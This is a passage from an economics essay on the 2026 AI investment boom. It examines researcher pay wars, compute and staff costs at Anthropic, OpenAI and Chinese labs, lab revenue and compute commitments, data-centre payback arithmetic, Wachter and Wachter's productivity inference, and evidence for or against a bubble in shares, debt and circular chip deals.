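Shares in a private lab are a large part of the attraction. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that, in one week of June 2026, Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left it for Anthropic. Two more Gemini researchers soon followed Jumper. According to Business Insider, the researchers left because Google pays in the shares of a company already worth over $4 trillion, while Anthropic and OpenAI could offer shares that might jump in value when they listed. If so, some of the high pay depends on investors' enthusiasm, as the bubble reading predicts, and new hires'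 shares may be worth less than they expected.

Competition for researchers was just as intense in China. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) counts more than 100 senior departures from leading internet firms in a year and gives 20m yuan ($2.78m) as the top annual package. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* reports packages of over 100m yuan, about $14m, for a handful of people at each company. It also reports that the minimum an ordinary researcher would accept rose from a little over 1m yuan to over 2m in a year, which is more informative because it shows that the increase extended well beyond a few stars.

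### Staff cost compared with compute

Even with pay like this, the labs spend more on computing than on people. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* compares three companies. The table gives the spending shares implied by its figures, which include stock pay.

| Company | Period | Total expenses | Compute | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $9.7bn | 70% | at most 30% | included under staff |
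| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $314m | 57% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $312m | 62% | 23% | 15% |

The Chinese figures come from share prospectuses. The Anthropic figures come from press reports, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for the company "somewhat speculative". But the gap has since widened. Anthropic's compute cost at least 2.3 times as much as its staff in 2025 and almost six times as much in the third quarter of 2026. Part of that increase was temporary, because $5.0bn of the quarter's compute came from short-term contracts, which Anthropic says cost significantly more than its long-term ones.

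OpenAI may be different. Epoch AI thinks compute was OpenAI's largest expense too, but left the company out because the reports on its finances were less clear. Compute made up only about $8bn of OpenAI's $19bn in R&D expenses in 2025, and stock pay could account for up to half of the rest.

### Where the extra pay goes

When the supply of experts is nearly fixed, employers who bid against each other mainly raise the pay of the same people. The clearest evidence on this comes from government spending. Most R&D spending goes on salaries, so Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested whether US scientists and engineers earned more in years when the federal government spent more on R&D. He used individual incomes from a large household survey covering 1968 to 1994 and adjusted for differences such as age and education.

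Researchers' pay did rise with federal research spending, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who depended heavily on defence work. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research this spending buys may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. A programme that appears to buy $130m to $150m of extra research would then buy only $100m. Pay also rose at firms that received no federal money, so their own research budgets bought less. In the same way, when Meta and OpenAI bid against each other, a hospital or small software company that needs machine-learning staff gets less for its money.

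How much research a pay rise adds depends on the elasticity of supply, roughly the percentage increase in the number of researchers for each 1 per cent increase in pay. Suppose 1,000 researchers earn $1m each and their pay rises by half. If the elasticity is ε, their number will rise to 1,000 × 1.5^ε.

| | Elasticity of 0.1 | Elasticity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers after the rise | 1,041 | 1,500 |
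| Increase in total pay | $562m | $1,250m |
| Value of the newcomers' other work | $51m | $625m |
| Transfer to researchers | $511m | $625m |
| Extra pay per added researcher | $13.6m | $2.5m |

At the lower elasticity, employers spend 56 per cent more and get 4 per cent more researchers. Nearly all of the extra spending is a transfer, like the supplier's profit in the price of a chip. At the higher elasticity, half of the extra spending is a real cost, because the 500 newcomers give up other work. In general, the share that is a real cost is ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the elasticity. This assumes that the newcomers' old jobs paid them what their work was worth, which is a bad assumption for universities.

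The lower figure is probably more accurate for the most senior people. A recruiter told 智能涌现 that only about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining run. Learning to do that requires access to a very large cluster, which few companies have. Junior researchers can come from physics or ordinary software jobs, so their number should respond much more to pay. An individual lab may see a far higher elasticity than the whole industry, because it can double its staff by hiring away a competitor's.

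Anthropic's third-quarter pay was equivalent to $6.8bn a year, and OpenAI's stock pay in 2025 was about $6bn. Together that is nearly a third of the roughly $40bn that the two labs spend on R&D compute in 2026. If each of their 9,300 employees would otherwise do work worth $500,000 a year, society gives up about $4.7bn of other work, or 12 per cent of the R&D compute bill, and the other $8bn of pay is a transfer. This rough calculation mixes two years and leaves out OpenAI's cash salaries, and the $500,000 is only a guess. If the figure were $1m, society would give up about $9.3bn, nearly three quarters of the pay, and only $3.5bn would be a transfer.

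### When a move costs society something

Two equally strong labs can bid up a researcher's pay without drawing her away from the lab where she is more useful. Suppose she adds $5m a year of new value at one lab and $4m at the other, and that whichever lab employs her also takes $3m of sales from its competitor. The first lab will pay up to $8m and the second up to $7m, so she works at the first and earns a little over $7m. If neither lab could take sales from the other, she would still work at the first but earn a little over $4m.

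Bidding can move a researcher to a job where her work is worth less to society when one of the employers can't bid what she is worth. Suppose a professor's research is worth $3m a year to society, but almost all of that value goes to people outside the university, which pays her $250,000. A lab that would earn $1.5m a year from her work offers her $1m. If her research there is worth $2m a year to society in total, she and the lab both gain from the move, but society loses $1m a year.

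Wells (2026) summarises some evidence of this in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. In the study Wells describes, Jurowetzki, Hain, Wirtz and Bianchini, of Aalborg University Business School and the University of Strasbourg, found that young AI researchers at leading universities had been moving to corporate laboratories over the past decade, and that the leading researchers among them produced less novel and less influential exploratory science after they moved.

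That result is worrying, but "less science" here refers only to published work. A researcher who stops publishing because her employer keeps its methods secret may be as inventive as before, and customers may benefit from what she finds, but other researchers can't build on it. Firms may also recruit people just after their best paper, when their later papers would tend to be less successful wherever they worked. Most moves in the decade studied happened before the 2025 bidding war, so the study can't show how much that bidding added. None of these caveats applies to the lost teaching, which seems to me harder to replace than the papers.

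The bidding also does real harm by disrupting teams. *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026) cites an Axios report that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro came out late partly because of low morale and departures. At the Chinese lab DeepSeek, ten core researchers among the nearly 300 people credited in the report on its V4 model had already left. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called team instability perhaps his greatest risk.

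Share prices are a poor measure of that damage. When Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three colleagues in August 2026, Alphabet's market value fell by more than a trillion yuan (about $140bn) during the day's trading. That is a fall of 3 or 4 per cent, which other news could easily cause. Even if Dean's exit caused all of it, investors may have expected Google to lose sales to competitors, which would not be a loss to society.

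Hiring people mainly to keep them from rivals would be the purest waste. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some UK staff to non-compete clauses of up to a year, and that some of them stayed on the payroll without working. Their pay was a transfer, but society lost the research they would have done in that time. California, where most of the large US labs are based, does not enforce such clauses, so this practice probably explains little of the bidding there.

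### What society gains when researchers move

Researchers who change firms take knowledge with them, which reduces the duplication that secrecy causes. 智能涌现 describes firms as buying "recipes" when they hire, and says a single full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan or more. If a new hire helps her employer avoid three failed experiments at 50m yuan each, the firm saves about $21m of computing. Her old employer loses some of its lead, but society avoids the expense of repeating those experiments.

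The publication's best example is Zhou Chang, who left Alibaba for ByteDance in 2024. It credits him with quickly advancing ByteDance's work on images and video, which became the basis of its Seedance video model. It is hard to know how long ByteDance would have taken without him. Such moves also have a drawback, because a lab that expects departing staff to take its recipes with them has less reason to pay for new ones. That matters most if labs already capture too little of the value they create.

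Some moves put people where they are more useful. ChinaTechNews reports that many of those leaving the Chinese giants started specialised companies or went to lead the use of AI in traditional industries, and that only about a dozen Chinese companies could still sustain heavy spending on pretraining. Society probably gains when an engineer leaves a pretraining team outside that dozen to automate a factory. The gain is less obvious when people move to a direct competitor. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team in a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent.

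High pay also attracts students to the field. 智能涌现 reports that doctoral interns in core areas earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, about half of what such interns earned in a month two years earlier. But these students will take years to become experienced researchers, and some would otherwise have gone into medicine or physics. Labs may not have to wait for them if coding agents can do more of the work. A lab could then get more research done by buying compute, and the shortage of people should matter less.

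### Pay that reflects a race and pay that reflects output

Very high pay can make sense without rivalry. A researcher who makes a $10bn annual R&D compute budget 1 per cent more effective saves $100m a year. This may explain Meta's offers just as well as a race does, since in 2025 Meta had a lot of computing power but had fallen behind in using it. However, if the researcher would have made the same improvement at her old lab, on an equally large budget, her move adds nothing for society and the effort to recruit her is wasted, even though her output can fully justify her pay.

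Growing compute should raise pay too. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a lab's R&D compute quadruples and its research labour stays the same, an extra researcher adds 87 per cent more progress. If labour doubles as well, the increase is 37 per cent. The doubling of ordinary researchers' pay in China is more than this would explain unless compute grew very fast, but the gap isn't huge.

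If pay rises with compute per researcher, and rises just as fast at firms outside the frontier, that would suggest researchers are paid more because they produce more. It would be evidence of a race if a lab matched a $5m offer from a direct competitor but let a similar researcher leave for a hedge fund offering the same amount, because the lab would be paying to keep the first researcher from the competitor. Labs have records of their counteroffers, but nobody outside has seen them.

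Google's reaction to Dean's departure is slight public evidence that it doesn't bid for researchers only to deny them to others. According to 万, Google tried to keep Dean and his colleagues, failed, and then planned to invest in their start-up, Discovery Loop, and supply it with cloud computing. But Discovery Loop aims to automate science and engineering, and Google might have been less generous if all four had gone to OpenAI.

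## Testing whether expected revenue justifies the spending

Labs can keep paying for researchers and computing only if customers eventually cover the costs. According to the large-market reading, customers will cover them, and firms would be building on roughly this scale even without rivals. This was mostly a forecast when the boom began, but by late 2026 the two largest independent labs were selling enough to check the forecast against their revenue.

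### What the labs earn

The Anthropic figures below come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The OpenAI figures come from *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue is calculated from its reported loss and margin.

| | Anthropic, Q2 2026 | Anthropic, Q3 2026 | OpenAI, Q2 2026 | OpenAI, Q3 2026 |
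|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6bn | $17.0bn | about $6.7bn | $10.0bn |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% | – | nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was nearly $17bn, twelve times what it was a year earlier, and OpenAI's nearly tripled. Together they took in about $27bn, an annual rate of $108bn. The sum is approximate because the two labs have historically calculated revenue differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

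The number of businesses paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year has also grown, from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Most of the company's revenue comes from the tokens customers use rather than from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). This revenue is fairly good evidence of real use, since customers who pay by the token stop paying when they stop using the model.

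Annualised revenue figures deserve more suspicion than quarterly ones. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) notes that in October OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50bn, $20bn less than it had told investors a month earlier. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the third-quarter rebound to OpenAI's newer models and business products.

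Serving a model appears to be profitable. According to Tully, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, but $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The figure fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter, when it spent nearly $10bn on computing. That spending includes computing for R&D. If R&D accounted for half of it, the margin on serving customers was about 76 per cent in the second quarter and 71 per cent in the third.

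The headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a higher margin. If it refers to serving costs in the second quarter, Anthropic spent about $1.7bn of its $5.6bn compute bill on serving customers and the rest on research. On either figure, customers pay far more than it costs to serve them, which makes it unlikely that labs are simply giving AI away. The dispute is about whether that margin can pay for the research.

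So far it has barely done so at Anthropic and has not come close at OpenAI. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter, its only profitable quarter in seven, and then lost $567m in the third. It blamed $5.0bn of expensive short-term computing and the $2.0bn charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge it would have made about $1.4bn. (The company's net loss of $104bn for the first nine months looks alarming but is mostly an accounting entry, because its convertible notes rose in value along with the company.)

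OpenAI lost $10.9bn in the third quarter, excluding $2.6bn of stock pay. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites the Journal's view that the company is still far from profitable. The two labs' costs, including stock pay, came to at least $41bn in the quarter. Their combined revenue would have to rise by about half to cover that. Each lab's revenue had just grown by nearly half in three months, but their costs are growing too.

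### Order books and what the labs have promised to pay

Cloud firms report the value of contracts that customers have signed but not yet used. Wachter and Wachter put this backlog at $627bn for Microsoft and $460bn for Google Cloud in March 2026, and at $553bn for Oracle, based on its results that month. Microsoft's backlog had doubled in a year and Oracle's had more than quadrupled. Oracle planned to raise its cloud infrastructure revenue from $18bn in its 2026 financial year to $144bn in 2030.

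Signed contracts are better evidence of revenue than forecasts, but much of the cloud firms' order books depends on a handful of customers. Oracle attributed most of the latest increase in its order book to large AI contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to use gigawatts of Amazon's chips, and Microsoft has first refusal on OpenAI's new capacity needs. If the labs can't sell enough, the cloud firms may not collect everything they are owed under these contracts. Some of the labs' money also comes from suppliers that have invested in them, which makes the labs' orders weaker evidence of demand from end customers.

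By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to $895.4bn of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. According to MarketWatch, it must pay $69.8bn by September 2027, another $377.7bn by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. The first year's payments are about equal to its current revenue of $68bn a year. Payments then average about $116bn a year until the end of 2030.

Anthropic roughly broke even in the third quarter, when it had $1.70 of revenue for each dollar of compute. At that ratio, an average compute bill of $116bn a year would require about $200bn of annual revenue, three times the current pace. That increase would be modest for a company that has just grown twelvefold in a year. But if revenue stopped growing at $68bn a year, the compute bill would exceed it by almost $50bn a year, before staff costs. Anthropic's $146.6bn of cash, investments and available credit would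 cover that gap for about three years.

Anthropic would have limited room to cut the bill. Tully found that 70 per cent of the $630bn in seven listed infrastructure deals is non-cancellable, so the company owes that money even if it never uses the machines. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. Until now, suppliers have bought most of the hardware, and Anthropic's capital spending was only $482m in the first half of 2026. It now plans to buy some of its own chips, which should cost less over time but puts more of the risk on its shareholders.

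The shortage of computing partly supports the large-market reading. Anthropic would not have paid a premium for $5.0bn of short-term capacity if it had machines to spare. But labs use perhaps half of their computing for R&D, and research aimed at keeping up with rivals also fills data centres. The shortage therefore shows that demand for machines exceeds supply now, but not how much of that demand would remain if the labs agreed to do less research.

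### The payback test

A data centre pays for itself if its revenue each year covers the wear on the equipment, the return investors could have had elsewhere, and the running costs. If capex is K, the useful life is L years and the required return is r, revenue must be at least

K/L + rK + running costs.

Four hyperscalers plan to spend $730bn in 2026. If the assets last five years, earning a 10 per cent return would require $219bn of revenue a year on top of running costs, made up of $146bn to recover the spending and $73bn for the return. If the assets last three years, the required revenue rises to $316bn a year.

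| Useful life | Capex divided by life | 10% return | Needed each year, before running costs | Equal yearly payments that return 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $243bn | $73bn | $316bn | $294bn |
| 4 years | $183bn | $73bn | $256bn | $230bn |
| 5 years | $146bn | $73bn | $219bn | $193bn |
| 6 years | $122bn | $73bn | $195bn | $168bn |

The simple test is slightly too strict because it requires a return on the full price every year, even though the firm recovers part of that price each year. The figures in the last column correct for this and are 7 to 14 per cent lower. The required return matters about as much. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors in AI require 15 per cent, which raises the five-year figure from $219bn to $256bn.

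Electricity adds relatively little to the cost. Wachter and Wachter use a figure of $40bn per gigawatt from the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, at which $730bn buys about 18 gigawatts of capacity. Running all of it day and night at a hypothetical $80 per megawatt-hour would cost about $13bn a year. Staff, repairs and network connections would cost extra.

Adding the cloud firms' revenue to the labs' revenue would count some money twice, as adding their spending does. The money that ultimately pays for the servers comes from outside these firms, from people who buy AI services or advertising and from companies that rent computing for their own use.

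The five hyperscalers' capex above its 2022 level comes to about $940bn for 2024 to 2026, which allows a rough test of the whole boom. Assuming a five-year life and a 10 per cent return, the machines need to earn about $280bn a year before running costs. If the five frontier labs use 55 per cent of the computing, and OpenAI and Anthropic use 48 per cent of the labs' share, then those two companies' share of the $280bn is about $75bn. That is close to the $81bn they are likely to spend on compute in 2026. Their annual revenue of $108bn covers that compute spending, but not all their other spending.

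The other $205bn or so is harder to check. It has to come from Google's and Meta's own products and from thousands of cloud customers, and no company separates what AI adds to its advertising income from what it would have earned anyway. The test is therefore clearest for a little over a quarter of the machines, and the result for those is fairly encouraging. But another trillion dollars of capex in 2027 would add $300bn a year to the revenue required.

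### How long the chips will earn money

Before 2022, large technology firms usually assumed that a server would last three or four years. They now assume five or six. Meta, for example, went from four years to 5.5 in three steps, the last of which was expected to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9bn. Wachter and Wachter estimate that such changes lowered reported depreciation at Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon by a combined total of more than $10bn a year. The assumption matters more now, because depreciating $730bn of new equipment over six years instead of three lowers the annual charge by $122bn.

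The firms argue that their equipment does last longer, and Microsoft credited software that made its servers more efficient. Rental prices also support the firms' argument, since the price of renting AI chips rose in 2026. An old chip is still worth running as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost.

Amazon, by contrast, has cut the useful life it assumes for some equipment from six years back to five. It also retired some equipment early, at a cost of $920m in the last quarter of 2024. Wachter and Wachter mention estimates of two to three years for AI chips in heavy use, but use four years themselves.

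The rental evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from a shortage. If supply catches up with demand, older chips will lose value first, since they do less work for the same electricity. A chip can also last five years and still earn too little to justify its price. Suppose its rent falls by a quarter each year. To earn a 10 per cent annual return over five years, the $730bn of equipment would have to bring in $300bn in the first year, about as much as equipment lasting only three years would need each year. By the fifth year, its income would have fallen to about $95bn.

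Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that buildings and power connections make up about a third of the cost of an AI campus. If they last 20 years, the yearly requirement is $183bn with five-year chips and $247bn with three-year chips. That makes the worst case about a fifth lower than in the table, though chip life still matters a great deal.

### What Wachter and Wachter infer from the spending

Jessica and Jonathan Wachter assume, rather than test, that revenue will justify the investment, and work out how productive AI must be for that to be true. Their argument, published in June 2026, has four steps.

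First, they treat the five hyperscalers' $155bn of capex in 2022 as the amount needed to replace worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the firms owned $620bn of it before the boom.

Second, they assume that firms invest until the last dollar just breaks even. In their model, the yield on the last dollar depends on productivity divided by the amount of capital, so if productivity is multiplied by m, firms want m times as much capital. The required return cancels out because it is the same before and after the change.

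Third, they add up the investment from 2024 to 2027, using forecasts for the last two years, and get $2,452bn. That money has to replace a quarter of the old equipment in the first year, expand the stock to m times its old size, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m] = 2,452.

The solution is m = 2.7. AI-sector productivity must have risen 2.7-fold, or the last dollars of this investment will lose money.

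Fourth, they convert this into economic growth. The AI sector made up about 3 per cent of output before the boom, so multiplying it by 2.7 adds about 5 per cent to GDP by 2030. They then assume a 50 per cent chance of another 2.7-fold increase in each of 2029 and 2030. One more increase brings the total extra growth to 20 percentage points, and two bring it to 58.

Only the figure of 5 comes from the investment data; the 20 and the 58 depend on assumed 50-50 odds. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter explains that the odds are even because nobody knows the true odds, and 50 per cent is the most uncertain number available. The 5 is still far above most estimates that start from the tasks AI can do. Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, which the paper cites, was a 0.7 percentage point gain in productivity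 over ten years.

The 2.7 is also less firm than it appears. The paper's estimate for 2027 makes up 44 per cent of the investment total, and the same method applied only to 2024 to 2026 gives a rise of about 2.0. If equipment wears out at 15 per cent a year, as Van Nieuwerburgh's mix of buildings and chips suggests, rather than 25 per cent, the paper's formula gives 2.2. Counting only part of the 2022 spending as AI raises the figure. If half of the $155bn was unrelated to AI, the rise would be about 4.4, but it would apply to a sector half the size and add about the same amount to GDP.

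### If the firms are wrong

The inference can't be used to defend the investment, because it starts from the assumption that the investment makes sense. Wachter and Wachter estimate what managers must believe, and they acknowledge that managers can be collectively too optimistic, as they were about fibre-optic cable in the 1990s.

Jessica Wachter thinks the gains are probably real, though she told The Capitol Forum that they might come in 2034 rather than 2030. She also pointed out that the fibre laid in the 1990s is now in use, so the overinvestment turned out to be useful.

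Unused fibre can still be used when demand arrives years later, but a chip bought in 2026 with a five-year life will be gone by 2031. If the gains arrive in 2034, firms will still have the buildings and power lines but will have to buy the chips again. A delay of a few years would therefore be much more expensive in AI than it was in telecommunications. Investors would lose money, and society would lose what the factories and electricity used for the first set of chips could have produced instead.

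### If part of the return comes from rivals

The inference has another weakness, even if every manager's forecast is correct. A racing firm also invests until its last dollar just breaks even, but part of that dollar's return comes at a rival's expense. Wachter and Wachter raise this problem, citing Dasgupta and Stiglitz's work on research races. In response, they repeat the calculation for each firm, assuming it will be the sole survivor. The implied rise in productivity is 2.0 at Amazon, 2.5 at Meta, 3.1 at Alphabet, 3.6 at Microsoft and 6.1 at Oracle.

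This shows that the result doesn't depend on adding the firms together. It doesn't account for the race, because each firm's spending still reflects everything it expects to earn, including what it expects to take from the other firms.

How much this matters depends on whether the race is new. If business stealing made up the same share of the last dollar's return in 2022 as now, it would drop out of the calculation, just as the required return does. Suppose instead that it made up none of that return in 2022 and makes up 43 per cent now, as in the earlier example of four labs, with no uncaptured benefit. The last dollar then earns its owner 1.75 times what it adds to output. In Wachter and Wachter's model, that alone would make firms want 1.75^1.5, or 2.3, times as much capital. A 1.16-fold rise in productivity would explain the rest of the increase, and the extra GDP would be about 1.7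 per cent rather than 5.

That is an extreme case. Cloud firms were already competing for one another's customers in 2022, so the true correction is probably much smaller. The model also leaves out benefits that spread beyond the AI companies. Jessica Wachter says that in the model the companies "grab the profits and we all just pay them money". If customers keep a large part of the gains, the 5 per cent could be too low.

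OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest results suggest some business stealing, but not that it explains most of their growth. The Straits Times describes OpenAI as regaining momentum through competitive models and aggressive price cuts while Anthropic's growth slowed. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower quarter partly to a weak period for its models relative to its rivals', and says demand may also dip in the summer. Yet the two companies grew at almost the same rate in the third quarter, and their combined revenue rose by nearly $9bn. Most of that increase can't have come from either lab taking the other's existing sales, although some new customers would have chosen the other lab if theirs had been worse.

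Price competition isn't waste either, because the revenue a lab gives up stays with its customers. According to Nolan, price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600m.

Even a build-out that passes the payback test could be too large for society. Suppose the 2026 equipment earns exactly the required $219bn a year after running costs, but $60bn of that is profit that rivals would otherwise have made. The industry then gains only $159bn a year from equipment that costs $219bn a year. The equipment is still worth building if customers gain $100bn a year that they don't pay for, but not if they gain only $20bn, even though the owners' profit is the same in both cases.

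## Testing for a bubble

Customers are paying for AI, but investors can still overpay for the companies that sell it. A bubble exists when prices or investment rest on beliefs that the evidence does not support. People may pay more for a share than the company's future profits can justify, often because they expect to resell it at a higher price. A firm may also build a data centre because it overestimates what customers will pay.

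A race can be wasteful even when everyone's beliefs are correct. In the earlier example, four firms know the prize is worth $400bn and still spend $300bn competing for it. A bubble can occur without rivals. A lone firm that spends $10bn on a data centre wastes $3bn if it should have expected the centre to be worth only $7bn. A race and a bubble can also occur together. If the four firms believe the $400bn prize is worth $600bn, they spend $450bn, which is more than the prize is actually worth.

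A crash doesn't prove that there was a bubble. Suppose a company has a one-in-five chance of being worth $1tn and will otherwise be worth $50bn. A fair price is $240bn, yet there is a four-in-five chance that its shares will lose 79 per cent of their value. A good test therefore depends on what investors could have known when they bought.

### Prices against plausible profits

Anthropic's stock market listing provides a price to test. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3bn on 19 November and ended its first day worth about $1.76tn. That is 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

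Suppose buyers of Anthropic's shares want a return of 10 per cent a year and expect the shares to sell for 25 times profit in five years. By then, Anthropic would have to be worth $2.83tn and earn $113bn a year, roughly what Apple earned in its 2025 financial year. With a profit margin of 30 per cent, it would need revenue of about $380bn, or growth of 41 per cent a year. If the shares sold for only 15 times profit and the margin were 20 per cent, it would need revenue of about $940bn, or growth of 69 per cent a year.

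The first case is plausible for a company whose revenue has just grown twelvefold in a year, though its adjusted operating margin would have to double from 15 per cent. The second is hard to believe. So the price is not absurd, but it leaves little room for disappointing results. The shares also opened 34 per cent above the offering price, although Anthropic's profits had not changed overnight. Banks often price new shares low to make sure they sell, so the jump is only weak evidence of a bubble.

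A broader measure compares share prices with average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (Storm, 2025) reports that this ratio passed 40 for the S&P 500 index of large US companies in November 2025, close to its record of 44 in December 1999. But a ten-year average understates what a fast-growing company like Nvidia earns now.

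*AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) estimates that companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2tn in market value between June and mid-November 2026. The labs' revenue was growing quickly during those months. Investors may have decided that suppliers would keep less of that revenue, or they may have wanted a higher return for the risk. If the first explanation is right, the fall is decent evidence that earlier prices were too high.

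### From cash flow to debt

Large technology firms used to carry less debt than other companies because their profits covered their investment. In 2025, the hyperscalers issued more than $100bn of bonds, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). That was about a quarter of their capex that year. According to BCP's *The AI Boom Reaches the Credit Markets*, AI companies could issue over $350bn in a year in the US investment-grade market, where safer companies borrow.

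Borrowing is normal for companies with long-lived assets, so the increase alone doesn't show that anyone is mistaken. Very long loans don't show that either. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI's debt bill* that Meta has sold bonds that run until 2065 and Alphabet has sold a 100-year note. No chip will last that long, but the buyers are relying mainly on the companies' advertising profits.

Loans that depend on a particular data centre are more informative. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 per cent of Hyperion, Meta's site in Louisiana, and Meta owns the rest. Schmedders reports that the project raised about $27bn of debt, around 90 per cent of its value. It has only $1.12 of cash available for each dollar of debt payments due, so if that cash fell by 11 per cent, it would no longer cover the payments. Meta can leave when the leases come up for renewal every four years, but it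 has to compensate the venture if the site then sells for less than an agreed minimum. The BIS calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because they work much like debt but mostly stay off the hyperscaler's balance sheet.

These lenders have thought about how they will be repaid, but many of them depend on the same few customers. According to Schmedders, when the rating agency S&P gave Meta a negative outlook, the debt behind two of the company's data centres got one too.

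CoreWeave's debt gives the clearest sign that lenders have become choosier. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that the company pays 7 per cent on nearly all its debt, because most of its customers have top credit ratings. But in November, buyers of its ordinary bonds, which finance further expansion, wanted 15 to 16 per cent. If bondholders would recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, the difference could reflect an extra default risk of about 14 per cent a year. The true figure is probably lower, because investors also charge for bearing risk.

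Lenders therefore charge much more to finance capacity that customers might order than capacity they have already ordered. That is the opposite of the careless lending we would expect in a bubble. The existing loans may still be too generous, since one CoreWeave loan runs about two years longer than the average customer contract backing it.

### Following the money through a circular deal

In September 2025, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100bn in OpenAI, which pledged to lease millions of Nvidia chips for ten gigawatts of data centres. Spread evenly, that is $10bn per gigawatt. If a gigawatt costs $40bn to build, as Van Nieuwerburgh estimates, the other $30bn has to come from elsewhere.

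About two thirds of the $40bn, or $27bn, goes on equipment. The table shows what happens to Nvidia's cash if it supplies all of that equipment at its recent operating margin of 67 per cent.

| Step, for one gigawatt | Nvidia's cash |
|---|---|
| Nvidia buys OpenAI shares | −$10bn |
| The data centre's owner buys Nvidia's equipment | +$27bn |
| Nvidia pays to make and sell the equipment | −$9bn |
| Balance | +$8bn, plus the OpenAI shares |

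Nvidia is in effect paying for $10bn of the $27bn sale itself. That part of the sale adds about $6.7bn to its operating profit. Investors who mistook these purchases for lasting outside demand, and paid $25 for each dollar of profit, would overvalue Nvidia by about $170bn.

If OpenAI failed, its shares would be worthless, but Nvidia would still be $8bn ahead. Whoever provided the other $30bn would own a data centre without a tenant. The main danger is therefore to outside lenders, who may read Nvidia's investment as a sign that the project is safe.

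In another type of deal, the chip maker AMD effectively gave OpenAI a discount on its chips by granting it the right to buy 10 per cent of AMD at a penny a share. Nvidia promised that until 2032 it would buy any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell. This protects CoreWeave's lenders, but Nvidia would have to pay just when its own chip sales were likely to be falling.

Circular deals were still small compared with Nvidia's profits. UBS's *AI growth intact despite rising debt funding* estimates that the arrangements between Nvidia, Oracle and OpenAI came to about 5 per cent of Nvidia's projected 2026 pre-tax earnings. The comparable figure for suppliers' loans to customers in the late 1990s was over 120 per cent. UBS sells investments, but its estimate is in line with Nvidia's results, since $10bn is about 3 per cent of annual operating profit at the latest rate. Disclosure is a bigger worry.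 Quartz (2026) reports a BIS warning that firms often reveal little about the terms and might pledge the same asset more than once.

### Why shares and loans disagreed

The BIS's January finding that share prices had run ahead of debt pricing comes from *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), which examined private credit, or lending by specialised funds rather than banks. AI companies paid 6.2 percentage points over a benchmark interest rate, and other borrowers paid 6.1. Loans to the two groups ran for similar periods, and lenders were about equally likely to demand collateral from each.

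Lenders therefore seemed to think AI companies were about as risky as other companies, while shareholders expected enormous profits. Aldasoro and colleagues concluded that lenders might be underestimating the risk or shareholders overestimating the profits.

Both groups could also be right, because two companies with the same chance of default should pay similar interest even if one might double in value and the other might grow twentyfold. The comparison also mixes different kinds of company. The AI loans averaged $169m and went to firms in artificial intelligence, big data and cloud technology, whereas the share prices that worry people are mostly those of giant listed companies. The gap is therefore poor evidence of a bubble.

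### The verdict of "Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?"

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, recommend judging each part of the AI industry separately. Their method has five steps:

1. Measure how much of a company's business really depends on AI.
2. Estimate what the company is worth under several profit forecasts.
3. Test whether its price is growing explosively.
4. Measure publicity and sales of new shares.
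5. Check whether the capex can pay for itself.

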